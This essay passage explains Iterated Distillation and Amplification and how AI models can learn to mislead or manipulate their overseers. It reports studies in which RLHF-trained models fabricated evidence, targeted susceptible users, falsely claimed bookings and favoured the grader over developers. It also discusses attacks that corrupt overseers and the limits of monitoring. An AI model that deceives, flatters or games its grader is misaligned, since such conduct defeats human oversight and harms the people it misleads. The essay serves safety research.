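The ratings are subjective, but the reasons behind them are useful. In IDA, the helper is the model that answers subquestions, and the main model is the one the process produces. The incentive to exploit the helper's flaws is low because the team needs correct answers, so it has reason to avoid asking its copies questions they would get wrong. The ability to exploit those flaws is high because the copies are so alike that each has inside information about the others' weaknesses. FAR.AI warned that a harmful answer in one part of the tree of questions could "infect" the rest.

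The table does not include IDA with reward training. This combination would presumably keep IDA's high ability and add the high incentive of the first two rows, which would make it riskier than any method listed.

### What happened when models trained on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues later looked for this effect in small language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), one model learns to predict human ratings, and another learns to produce outputs that the first predicts people will rate highly. The researchers used two tasks with known answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program.

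People then judged the models' work without knowing whether it came from before or after RLHF. Thirty-five readers had three minutes for each reading question, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. After RLHF, the judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, depending on the set-up, but the answers were correct hardly more often. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41 to 65 per cent in one version of the reading task, from 47 to 70 per cent in another, and from 30 to 48 per cent in the programming task. The models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote.

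Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll re-examined this result in ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and gave good reason to doubt that it is the clear demonstration of Dai's worry with human judges that it had seemed to be. They reported that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions couldn't be answered from what remained. The model that gave the rewards was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right, and the model in training often had too little of the story to find the right answer. About 30 per cent of the programming problems were also cut short.

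Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading task with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas the original set-up had shown no gain. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. They couldn't afford to rerun the other versions, and they didn't repeat the tests with people. Their result shows that telling the truth can be the easiest way to a good score when the judge can check the facts, but it doesn't show that RLHF never teaches models to mislead.

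The flawed experiment is still informative about IDA because H often relies on the copies for most of what a long document contains, which puts H in the same position as that reward model. H can reward accuracy only if the copies check the document independently and report what they find. Otherwise, H can reward only what sounds accurate, and training would favour the answers that Wen and colleagues saw.

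### Targeting the people who can be fooled

A model can learn to manipulate people even when only some of its judges are gullible. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. In each round, the model talked to users and then trained on their feedback. It had already been through safety training and at first behaved well in most of the settings. Within a few rounds, it had learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft in users who gave better ratings for encouragement.

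In one setting, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and the researchers made only 2 per cent of them susceptible. Each user's background information hinted at whether they were easily led or independent. The model learned to use these hints, encouraging the susceptible users' harmful plans while giving the other 98 per cent suitable advice. Tests for flattery and toxic language found no difference between this model and the original.

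The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The researchers also used a second model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This removed only the manipulation that the filter could detect, so training still rewarded other forms. In a setting where a booking tool always failed, the model trained without the filter learned to tell users that it had booked their tickets. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

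Williams and colleagues thought that paid raters would be harder to target than users, because a model usually has no information about who will rate its answer and so can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. They made an exception for raters who talk to the model themselves, since the conversation reveals information about them. The exception applies to H, who questions the copies in every session and stays the same from round to round. A reward-trained model would therefore have both the incentive and the information to adapt to H in particular.

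H is better off than those users in other ways. The users judged each conversation without help, often without seeing what the model had done, and the susceptible ones wanted to hear what the model told them. H can ask another copy whether the booking went through. Since the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of how training responds to exploitable feedback than of how often real people give it.

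### Rewarding one step at a time

Some manipulation takes preparation. A model might define a term slightly oddly in one answer, so that H misreads a later answer and approves of it. Suppose H gives an honest opening answer 0.8 and the odd definition 0.7. The later answer gets 0.8 after an honest opening but 1.0 after the odd definition. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it compares

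0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6 with 0.7 + 1.0 = 1.7

and favours the trick, even though H liked the odd definition less when it appeared.

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, proposes to train each step only on its own reward. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Each step earns

r = r^I + r^A

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The overseer looks ahead, but training doesn't pass any later reward back to an earlier step. In the example the opening answer is worth 0.8 if honest and 0.7 if not, so honesty wins. A model trained in this way has no reason to learn a plan whose purpose the overseer can't see, since the plan would bring it no additional approval.

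This also answers the objection, raised under Cotra's post, that rewards for each improvement add up to a reward for the final outcome. They do so only if training sums them. The drawback is that the model can use only as much foresight as its overseer recognises. IDA is meant to ease this limit by making the overseer more capable every round.

MONA doesn't lower the flattering answer's reward of 0.9, because that answer fools H in a single step. *MONA* presents the method as a trade in which developers get less multi-step reward hacking but still face the single-step kind, which is easier to deal with. The trade looks worthwhile for IDA. Copies answer several subquestions in one session, and each answer can affect what H asks next, so rewarding the whole session would give the copies an incentive to steer H. Scoring each subanswer separately would remove that incentive.

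### Models that work out what the grader wants

In all these cases, a model could learn to mislead its judge without knowing that the judge exists. But recent models sometimes reason about the person or system that scores them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise because it behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

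The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided this problem by changing a model's beliefs. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented memos, articles and style guides. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents implied that the grader rewards honesty, while the leadership prefers finishing the task. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. If the model follows its developers' preferences, the first copy should keep the promise more often than the second. If it seeks reward, the second copy should keep it more often.

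They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. In another 14 coding tests, the documents described preferences about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions again sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents described conflicts between other authorities, such as users and European law, the results changed comparatively little, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general.

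*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear, so reward training evidently doesn't always produce reward-seeking. Nobody has yet shown which differences between o3 and Olmo 3 account for the results.

In the o3 experiment, what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted. In IDA, H is usually both the grader and the person whose wishes count, so a model that does whatever H rewards will often do what H wants. The exceptions are answers that H would score differently after learning more about them, such as the flattering answer. In those cases, a reward-seeking model would aim for the higher score. If it understood H well enough, it could do so on a new kind of question without first finding the flaw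 in H's scoring by trial and error.

Variety in training may make this more likely. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model in which reward-seeking competes with habits that each suit one kind of task. If a system makes 1,000 attempts in training, each specialized habit gets practiced in about 100 of them when there are ten kinds of task, but in only one when there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in all 1,000 attempts either way. In the mathematical model, reward-seeking can win even if it starts out very rare, as long as the tasks are varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

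Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, tries to test such arguments by measurement. It introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and tests it on real training runs.

IDA would train one model on questions about transit, medicine, law and anything else people ask, with the same H behind every score. Training by imitation on such varied questions would mostly teach the model how H answers, but if it were trained for reward, pleasing H would be the one skill that raised its score on every question. The new model would then advise H in the next round of scoring, which none of these experiments allowed. A model that had learned to flatter H could advise H to give the flattering answer 0.95, and training would then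 reward its successor even more for giving that answer.

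## Protecting the human supervisor from corrupting inputs

Christiano proposed limiting what each person in the team sees until every message is too simple to do harm, because a model can't mislead H with a message that H never reads. He called an input an attack if it makes a normally cooperative overseer stop cooperating. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), by the researcher William Saunders, gives misleading philosophical arguments and blackmail as examples. An attack could also be an odd phrase that happens to trigger a quirk in the reader's brain.

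Attacks can come from outside the system, such as one that a tram builder might hide in a planning document. They can also come from the model itself, especially if reward training has led it to find a flaw in H's judgement.

### How one message spreads

Suppose one document in the transit comparison contains an argument that makes H recommend the tram regardless of the evidence. In HCH, the ideal tree, everyone is a copy of H. The copy who reads the document is convinced and repeats the argument in the answer, which convinces the copy above, and so on up to the top. A corrupted copy can also put the argument into new subquestions, passing it down to copies who would never have seen the document.

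An ordinary organisation has some protection because its members differ, so an argument that fools the accountant may not fool the engineer. A tree of identical overseers lacks this protection. Real IDA teams consist mostly of models, but that doesn't help much. Christiano expected a model that imitates people well to fail on the same inputs as they do.

A bigger tree also has more points where something can go wrong. Christiano imagined that on one day in a million he might feel like wrecking everything. The ten-level tree that a reader asked him about would take about 1.1 billion days of work, so at that rate it would include about 1,100 such days.

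### Why voting doesn't stop an attack

Developers can deal with rare, random lapses by giving several copies the same task and following the majority. Christiano called this reliability amplification. If three copies vote and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a lapse, the chance that at least two fail together is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

In the ten-level tree, that reduces the expected number of failures from 1,100 to about 0.003, but it requires doing each piece of work three times.

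The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which they don't if all three read the same corrupting argument. Voting makes the copies' usual response more certain, whether that response is good or bad, so it can help even an argument that works only some of the time. If an argument persuades H 60 per cent of the time, depending on H's mood that day, it persuades a majority of three copies 65 per cent of the time, a majority of 11 copies 75 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 copies 98 per cent of the time.

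Christiano therefore wanted a second process, security amplification, which combines copies into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), written by Alex Zhu and endorsed by Christiano, describes this as narrowing the set of questions that make the group "go insane".

Christiano measured security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. He wanted each round of security amplification to multiply this difficulty. Doubling it every round would make attacks about a billion times harder to find after 30 rounds, while adding the initial difficulty every round would make them only 31 times harder to find.

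### Splitting questions until they are safe

Christiano's argument that this is possible compares two levels of complexity. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and let k₀ be the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose k₀ is less than k_A, so that all the questions too simple to split are safe.
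2. When a more complex question arrives, the team splits it until every piece is simpler than k_A.
3. No piece can then corrupt the person who reads it.
4. An attack on the whole team therefore has to be more complex than k_A.
5. Developers build the next team from members who are each as secure as this whole team, and repeat the process until any remaining attack is too complex for anyone to find.

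The limit has to apply to answers as well as questions. Otherwise a short question could get a long, corrupting answer.

The argument also assumes that a team of cooperative people will be cooperative as a whole. Christiano regarded this as an open problem. The assumption can fail, as in the example of the team that skips the public consultation because it would delay the best-scoring plan.

### What counts as a simple question

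To define complexity, Christiano imagined a well-meaning person making up questions at random. Sometimes the person types random characters, and sometimes the person asks about something that happened to them. Half the time, the person first makes up a larger question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that this procedure produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

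k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. A question that comes up one time in 1,024 has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up one time in a million has about 20.

A question's complexity by this measure has little to do with how hard it is to answer. "What is consciousness?" is very hard to answer but fairly simple, because people often ask it. A page of text worded to break down one particular reader is complex, because hardly anyone would produce it by chance. The person making up the questions has to be well-meaning, since someone who enjoyed inventing attacks would produce them often, and the attacks would then count as simple.

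The measure can also describe attacks found by search. If a model drafts n random messages and sends the one that H finds most persuasive, the search adds at most log₂ n bits of complexity. A thousand drafts add about 10 bits and a million add about 20. Reward training can search this way over many rounds, so Christiano needed even the simplest attack to be far too complex for such a search to find.

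### When splitting makes a question simpler

A subquestion is not automatically simpler than the question it came from. Suppose that answering any larger question involves N subquestions, and that Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the larger questions that lead to a particular subquestion Q′. Since the person making up questions picks a subquestion half of the time,

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

If the original question accounts for at most 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets, then µ(Q′) is at least µ of the original question, and Q′ is no more complex. Someone who sees only Q′ must therefore have at most a 1 in 2N chance of guessing which larger question it came from.

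Christiano worked out the case of N = 16. Since 2N is then 32, or 2⁵, each subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original question. The table applies this to larger questions that are equally likely and each have a complexity of 40 bits.

| Larger questions that lead to Q′ | Bits discarded | Upper limit on the complexity of Q′ |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 42 bits |
| 32 | 5 | 40 bits |
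| 64 | 6 | 39 bits |
| 1,024 | 10 | 35 bits |

Christiano's example of a good subquestion was about when some event happened. It could come up in working out whether the event helped cause the Great Depression or resulted from the Spanish flu. Similarly, "What does a tram stop cost?" could be part of thousands of questions about transport. "Would the number 9 night bus reach the hospital before the cleaners' shift?" reveals much more of the original question, so it may be no simpler.

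The table gives upper limits on complexity, and a subquestion may be simpler if people often ask it for its own sake. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition of complexity and hoped someone would find a better one. Still, the definition shows what the argument requires of H. H must split a question into pieces that are not only shorter but also so general that nobody can tell from a single piece what the team is working on.

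### How much is safe to read

Christiano then asked how many random questions it would take to find an attack on a thoughtful AI researcher who knew about the danger. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds for 40 hours a week would produce at least two million a year. He guessed that a question written by someone trying to find an attack would be 10 to 1,000 times as likely to succeed as a random one, so a year's work by the ten would be worth between 20 million and two billion random questions.

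He concluded that developers could directly test whether 100 million (10⁸) random questions contained an attack, and he would have been surprised if a careful overseer failed the test. He felt fairly unsafe relying on 10³⁰ questions and didn't know where in between attacks would begin to appear. In bits, these two figures are

log₂ 10⁸ ≈ 27 and log₂ 10³⁰ ≈ 100

No test could settle the higher figure. Even at two billion questions a year, it would take about 5 × 10²⁰ years.

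Saunders worked out roughly what a person could read within these limits.

| What H reads | At 10⁸ possible inputs | At 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lower-case letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| A greyscale picture with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

He treated Christiano's figures as the size of a fixed list of inputs that H may see, but Christiano was counting random draws, in which common questions recur. The conversion is therefore inexact, though it gives a good sense of how little H would get to read.

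Christiano felt comfortable with inputs of up to about ten words, the length of "How much does it cost to build one tram stop?" In Ought's film-review experiment, a rebuttal could run to 200 characters, or around 35 words, which is close to the length he thought unsafe. Yet misleading quotations got past Ought's judges because the judges saw too little of the review. An overseer limited to ten words would be safer from corrupting arguments but would see even less of what a report left out.

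### High-bandwidth and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders distinguished two kinds of overseer that readers of Christiano's essays tended to confuse. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day, and reads as much of the material as time allows, as well as the answers that come back. A low-bandwidth overseer reads only inputs from a limited list and passes everything else unread to other copies.

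| | High-bandwidth overseer | Low-bandwidth overseer |
|---|---|---|
| What H can see | Any request in ordinary language, and whole answers | A few words at a time |
| What developers need | Helpful people who can split tasks into manageable pieces | Explicit methods for splitting every task, including tasks that call for judgement |
| What H contributes | Common sense and skills that H can't explain | Only what H can do with tiny pieces |
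| Main danger | One corrupted copy corrupts the others | The team can't do the task well enough |

Saunders thought developers could try some version of high-bandwidth IDA straight away. He took Christiano to believe that a high-bandwidth overseer would probably become misaligned after enough rounds, although Christiano also thought specially training the finished model might make up for an insecure overseer. Saunders suggested using high-bandwidth oversight for limited tasks and a limited time, while researchers worked on something safer.

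If the low-bandwidth version has a finite list of inputs, developers can show H every input in advance and record the responses in a lookup table, which can then do H's job. At 30 seconds per input, a table for 10⁸ inputs would take about 400 person-years of full-time work, which a large team could manage. Saunders concluded that anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth IDA could do it.

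This approach might still work, because computers do complicated things with parts much simpler than this table. A fixed table also helps guard against manipulation, because developers could inspect its entries before training began, and training could teach the model no more about H than the table contained.

Christiano had some evidence that small pieces can be enough even for a skill like recognising pictures. In a game inspired by Geoffrey Irving's thinking about debate, two debaters try to convince a judge about what an image shows. One might say that it shows a cat because the ears are pointy, and then that one ear is bounded by two lines meeting at 60 degrees. If they end up disagreeing about a single pixel, the judge may look at that pixel. Christiano played three rounds and believed the honest debater could win quite easily. A team could follow the same chain in reverse, from pixels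 to lines to ears to a cat. Saunders pointed out that this is nothing like how people look at pictures. In his view, low-bandwidth IDA requires people to work out explicit rules for reasoning, and the AI learns those rules rather than learning to reason from people.

### Working on a message without reading it

Christiano's procedure for this is called meta-execution. H works with references to things instead of the things themselves. When a message arrives, H learns only that there is a string of characters called x. H asks for x to be divided into words, and other copies of H each look at one word and answer questions about it. Further copies work out that the words form a statement, that the statement denies something, and so on. Together they work out what the message means without any of them reading the whole message.

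Christiano used thought experiments to test this against several kinds of attack. In the first, H breaks down on seeing the phrase "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows about this weakness. Under meta-execution, one copy of H sees the word "solitaire" and another sees "playing", but no copy sees the whole phrase. An attacker would have to get the copies to write the phrase themselves while working, and H can make that harder by varying the wording at random. The method can't help if H breaks down at a phrase as common as "one more", and Christiano accepted that such an overseer would be too fragile to start with.

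Arguments that are more convincing than they should be are harder to deal with, because somebody has to evaluate them eventually. Christiano suggested that the team check each step separately, with one copy asking only whether a conclusion follows from two premises. Another copy would then read the record of these checks and decide whether they justify believing the argument. If a single step was misleading, the team could split it further.

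Christiano saw one way for an attack to survive. An argument might convince H, still seem convincing when H looked at a record of how it had done so, and still seem convincing in a record of that record. No amount of splitting would expose such an argument. He found it very hard to think of a plausible example and wasn't sure it would count as a flaw, since H would have approved, at every level, of being persuaded.

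A bad argument can also go undetected because it leaves out evidence, as the false claims in Ought's film-review experiment did. Checking each step more closely doesn't help unless someone also asks what is missing. Zhu also described the risk that an assistant could accidentally persuade someone of almost anything, even to become a suicide bomber, while reasoning only in ways the person approved of. Zhu considered this potentially severe but not fatal to the plan, partly because a more rational person could be led to fewer such conclusions.

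Christiano's last case was an attack on a gut feeling that H can't explain or break into parts. For example, a disturbing thought experiment might make H panic and answer irrationally. The team could ask about many variations of the same case and treat H's reaction as only one piece of evidence.

Christiano later added a note to this proposal. He still found the basic approach plausible, but it had become clear to him that meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

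### Does corrigibility survive being split up?

Wei Dai questioned whether an overseer who sees only small pieces of a task could still be corrigible. Translation was already an example of a skill that people can't break into parts, and Dai thought that helping someone while leaving them in charge might be another. To help a user this way, H forms a picture of the user from everything H knows, works out what the request means, and weighs it against the user's values and control of the situation. H can't explain most of this process and couldn't do it while seeing only ten words at a time.

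Dai expected such an overseer to take requests too literally and often fail to notice that they were ambiguous. If told to find a transit plan that residents won't complain about, the team might look for a plan that makes complaining difficult. Christiano had suggested that a team could relearn a lost skill from books or outside experts. But an attack could corrupt an outside expert who saw large pieces of material, and an expert who saw only small pieces couldn't use the skill either.

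Part of this disagreement was about what "corrigible" means. Dai described an AI that is asked to make money and secretly hacks into the user's bank, without knowing that the user would object. Christiano called that a lack of competence. In his sense, the AI would be incorrigible only if it hid the hacking because it knew the user would stop it. He thought developers could prevent such deliberate concealment more easily than they could prevent every misunderstanding. Dai admitted he had seriously misunderstood the term, and Christiano called the criticism reasonable but not decisive.

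The reply helps with manipulation, because a team can misunderstand its user without manipulating anyone. It helps less with protecting the user, because a team that can't understand the user well will also struggle to tell whether its answer informs the user or exploits a weakness.

Christiano hoped to find a small core of simple questions and answers that would never lead a team into incorrigible behaviour, and from which larger teams could learn to understand people better. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about a 50 per cent chance that it would rest on an explicit core that researchers understood. Otherwise, it would rest on a messier core learned from people.

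Dai then wondered why this would need people at all, since programmers could write the rules into a computer if H only follows rules for handling tiny pieces. Zhu's FAQ lists a similar worry as an open problem, that splitting tasks safely might mean building an AI "out of human transistors". Christiano answered that the rules might produce a program that worked but was too slow to be useful, and IDA could train a fast model to approximate it. He added that even very short human answers can express more than anyone could write by hand.

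### A harmful program made of harmless steps

In 2018, Christiano offered prizes for pointing out problems with his approach. One critic argued that protecting each person doesn't protect the system they form. Meta-execution can carry out any computation, given enough steps. A message could therefore contain instructions for a harmful program, and a team could run the program without anyone understanding it, as in Yudkowsky's "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

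Hackers already do something like this to ordinary software. In return-oriented programming, an attacker makes a computer do what they want without adding new code, by running short fragments of the existing program in a new order.

The critic accepted that a procedure which can run any program won't necessarily run whatever it receives, since a sensible team would analyse the message instead of following it as instructions. But the critic also noted that systems often turn out to be able to run arbitrary programs even though nobody designed them to. Saunders added that if developers accept this risk and hope harmful inputs are hard to find, limiting what each person sees may make those inputs harder to spot. The system as a whole would then be less secure, even though each member was better protected.

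In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, models failed to detect deception after splitting up a conversation, which lends his point some support. Zhang and colleagues' recursive language models resemble meta-execution, because the main model can pass on pieces of a text without reading them. But the purpose of this design is to handle long texts, and the main model is allowed to read any passage, so the systems' scores don't show that this method keeps attacks out.

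Dai raised a related concern that explicit rules for splitting tasks could contain mistakes, because writing them is much like programming. A model could exploit a faulty rule even if nobody on the team had a weakness.

### The cost, and the flaws that remain

A system that reads everything a few words at a time may be too slow or too limited to compete with less cautious ones. Hubinger thought a low-bandwidth overseer was unlikely to be competitive and preferred to filter out strange inputs. Christiano seems to have been less sure. Dai recalled that Christiano was about evenly split between the two kinds of overseer when he last discussed them.

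Another suggestion in these discussions was to combine high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth oversight. A high-bandwidth team would design the core for a low-bandwidth system, or act as its overseer, in case unaided people weren't clever enough. Running the team briefly on a few carefully chosen inputs would reduce its exposure to attacks. But if an attack did get through, the corrupted team would be designing the rules for the whole low-bandwidth system.

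Christiano acknowledged a more basic limit, which is that security amplification followed by distillation removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. Training can introduce others, and a model may be unable to learn a completely secure way of behaving. Christiano also said that security amplification can't by itself protect an overseer from the model being trained. H has to judge that model's answers in every round, and even a ten-word answer can be a lie. "The night bus would carry only forty people a week" contains nothing that could corrupt H, but if the number is false, H may cancel the bus. To catch the lie, the team needs to know how the model arrived at forty.

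## Checking how the model reaches its answers

Suppose a copy gives H a figure of forty passengers a week for the night bus. It may have calculated this from ticket sales and hospital shift times, or it may have learned over many rounds that H likes cheap plans and cancels any route with fewer than fifty passengers, and so chose a number below fifty. The answer looks the same to H either way, so H would have to check how the copy reached it. Both methods involve thinking about people, because estimating how many cleaners will catch a bus requires thinking about cleaners.

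### Why honest and manipulative reasoning look alike

Garrabrant and Shah disagreed about whether an overseer could distinguish those two ways of reaching forty. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant called modelling people "close" to manipulating them. He meant that someone looking inside the model would find it hard to tell which it was doing, not that a model doing one was likely to start doing the other. He thought that if researchers really tried for the next twenty years, they might learn to distinguish a superintelligent model thinking about physics from one thinking about people, but he had no hope that they could distinguish a model trying to manipulate H from one doing honest work in IDA.

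A participant in the earlier forum thread suggested as a reason that good communication turns into manipulation by small steps. A writer who wants H to understand the cleaners' situation might choose a clear example, while a writer who wants H to fund the bus might choose a more moving but less typical example. There is no obvious line between the two. When a model designs a transistor, by contrast, tricking the judge is a completely different activity from the honest strategy of mastering transistors, so it should stand out.

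Garrabrant wrote in the thread that developers can use a rule that excludes some good behaviour, as long as it excludes all the bad behaviour and allows enough good behaviour to be useful. A rule such as "think about transistors and never about people" might work, although it would also exclude honest work with people.

Shah agreed that overseeing a model gets harder when its task is close to manipulation. He expected a model in IDA to pick up some information about people, but thought the oversight would be "good enough" to keep it from manipulating them. He also suspected, with many caveats, that training usually produces the behaviour its designers intended, which would leave overseers less to catch. Garrabrant came to think that he and Shah disagreed mainly about transparency, by which he loosely meant everything that helps people oversee a model's reasoning.

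### What a passed review is worth

If nobody can look inside the model, H has to judge it by its results. In the transit example from *Thoughts on Human Models*, the developers test the system on data for an invented city, then on data for a much stranger one. The designs look reasonable and come with supporting arguments and figures, but approval of them counts for less if the system has information about the people judging them.

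Say that 10 per cent of the system's designs are good, and that reviewers pass 95 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. The chance that a passed design is good is

(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10) ≈ 0.51

so the review has raised the chance from 10 per cent to 51 per cent. Now say that the system has learned what reviewers like, and 80 per cent of its bad designs pass. The chance becomes

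(0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.80) ≈ 0.12

The reviewers are as careful as before, but their approval now means almost nothing. In the first case, a second independent approval would raise the chance to 91 per cent, but in the other it would take 13 approvals in a row to reach even odds. Even that assumes the reviewers make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if the system has learned to exploit weaknesses that most people share.

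Kumar and Garrabrant compared this with studying for an exam. A student's score is good evidence of what they know if they learned the material, but if they practised on past papers instead, a high score may show only that they are good at passing exams.

Keeping a system ignorant of people doesn't completely remove the risk that it will manipulate them. When reviewers reject a design, the developers change the system and try again, and eventually a version that fools the reviewers gets through. But the developers repeat this cycle only a few times, while a system that learns from human judgement during training adjusts to that judgement at every step.

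Shah thought the argument was correct but much less important than getting the training method right. He also pointed out that a system whose designs suit people must already contain some information about what people want, unless the designs suit them by luck. A useful audit therefore can't be completely independent of the system.

The arithmetic gives his view some support. If knowing about people raises the share of good designs to 60 per cent, then even when 80 per cent of the bad ones pass, the chance that a passed design is good is

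(0.60 × 0.95) / (0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.80) ≈ 0.64

which is better than the 51 per cent that the ignorant system achieved. The break-even point is a system with about 47 per cent good designs. But nearly all of this confidence comes from the assumption that the training worked. A developer who doubts that assumption, and is holding a review for that reason, learns little from the result.

Readers of Kumar and Garrabrant's post suggested ways to restore some independence. Developers could train the system on a deliberately distorted version of human approval, then see whether it still avoids designs that people hate. If it does, it may also cope with the natural gap between what people approve of and what they want. Another reader proposed building many models of what the reviewers might want, all consistent with their past judgements. Developers would use half of the models to help choose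 a design and hold back the other half to test it. A transit network also has travel times and breakdowns that anyone can measure. H's team could use the same methods on some subquestions, but they couldn't check a judgement about what a city owes its night workers against measurements like these.

### Knowing what the model knows

Christiano wanted the overseer to rely on more than results. He used the term "informed oversight" for the overseer's ability to work out everything a model knows about how good its proposed answer is. Arbital's *Informed oversight* expresses this as a requirement that the overseer's score for an answer be an efficient estimate of the answer's real value, meaning that the model can't predict whether the score will be too high or too low. If the model can predict that H's team will overrate a certain kind of answer, it could score higher by giving that kind of answer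 than by giving a better one.

An overseer can be cleverer than the model and still fail to meet this requirement. For example, a model asked for an original story might copy one from an obscure book. The model has information identifying the book, but the overseer might have to search every book ever published to find it.

In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define what an overseer would need. A question-answering system is ascription universal if it is better informed than any computation simpler than itself. Christiano focused mostly on systems only slightly more powerful than the computations they have to understand. "Ascription" refers to the ways someone might reasonably attribute beliefs to a computation, including one that would never report them. If a chess program keeps steering towards a certain ending, for example, an observer can infer from its moves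 that it believes the ending is won.

Write E₁ for the overseer's expectations, E₂ for the beliefs that someone has attributed to the model, and E for our own expectations. The overseer dominates the model, from our point of view, if for every quantity z and every suitable fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

E[z | Φ] = E[E₁[z] | Φ]

If the overseer is universal, then whatever we learn about what it and the model each believe, our best guess is still whatever we expect the overseer to say. Suppose we want to know how many people would use the night bus. The overseer believes the copy's figure of forty, but we discover that the copy's calculations point to four hundred. If this makes us change our guess to four hundred, the overseer wasn't universal.

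In the safety argument, the overseer rewards each answer according to how good it expects the answer to be, and the model chooses whichever answer earns the higher reward. So when the model prefers one answer to another, the overseer must expect the preferred answer to be better. We trust the overseer's beliefs over the model's and our own, so we should expect it to be better too. And if the model has a plan to trick the overseer, we shouldn't expect the plan to work.

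This is a demanding definition, and Christiano called it preliminary. It depends on whose expectations E stands for, so a company's engineers might regard their overseer as universal when its users don't. A low-bandwidth overseer can't use skills like the translator's and so no longer counts as universal by our standards. Limiting the overseer's bandwidth, which protects H from corrupting messages, may therefore keep H's team from understanding the model.

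Hubinger raised a problem that matters more for manipulation. A system that searches for misleading answers could be replaced with a table that lists the answers it would have given. An inspector would find no search or hidden beliefs in the table, but the answers would be just as misleading. Distillation could produce something like this table. So could reward training, if the model happens to give a flattering answer and training reinforces it. The model would then contain no knowledge of the trick for the overseer to discover. Christiano's answer to problems of this sort was that the overseer should be universal with respect to the whole process, including whatever selected the model, and not only the finished model.

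For a similar reason, Hubinger wanted a team built from an earlier version of the model to look for attacks during training, so that the developers could retrain from just before one began. If an attack persists once it appears, the team can find the first version that has it by repeatedly inspecting the middle one of the remaining versions and ruling out half of them. Searching 1,024 saved versions this way takes about ten inspections.

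Dai asked what "looking for attacks" would consist of and how the team could be sure of finding every kind. Hubinger admitted this was the hard part and still very open. He hoped the team could avoid having to list the possible attacks by approving only models it could verify were being transparent, and having the developers retrain any it was unsure about. This approach resembles Garrabrant's idea of a line that excludes some good behaviour to be safe, but it requires knowing what a transparent model's internals look like.

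### Checking steps, changing facts and searching for failures

Shah was counting on several tools together, including process feedback. If the copy has to list the ticket records behind its estimate, another copy can check some of them, which makes it much harder to invent a convenient number. The drawback, as he and Garrabrant had agreed, is that the model learns about H from H's judgements about good reasoning.

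Process feedback also relies on the listed steps being the ones that produced the answer. Current language models usually write out some reasoning before they respond, and overseers read it for signs of trouble, but a model doesn't have to write everything down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than the company's earlier models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. More generally, Britain's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

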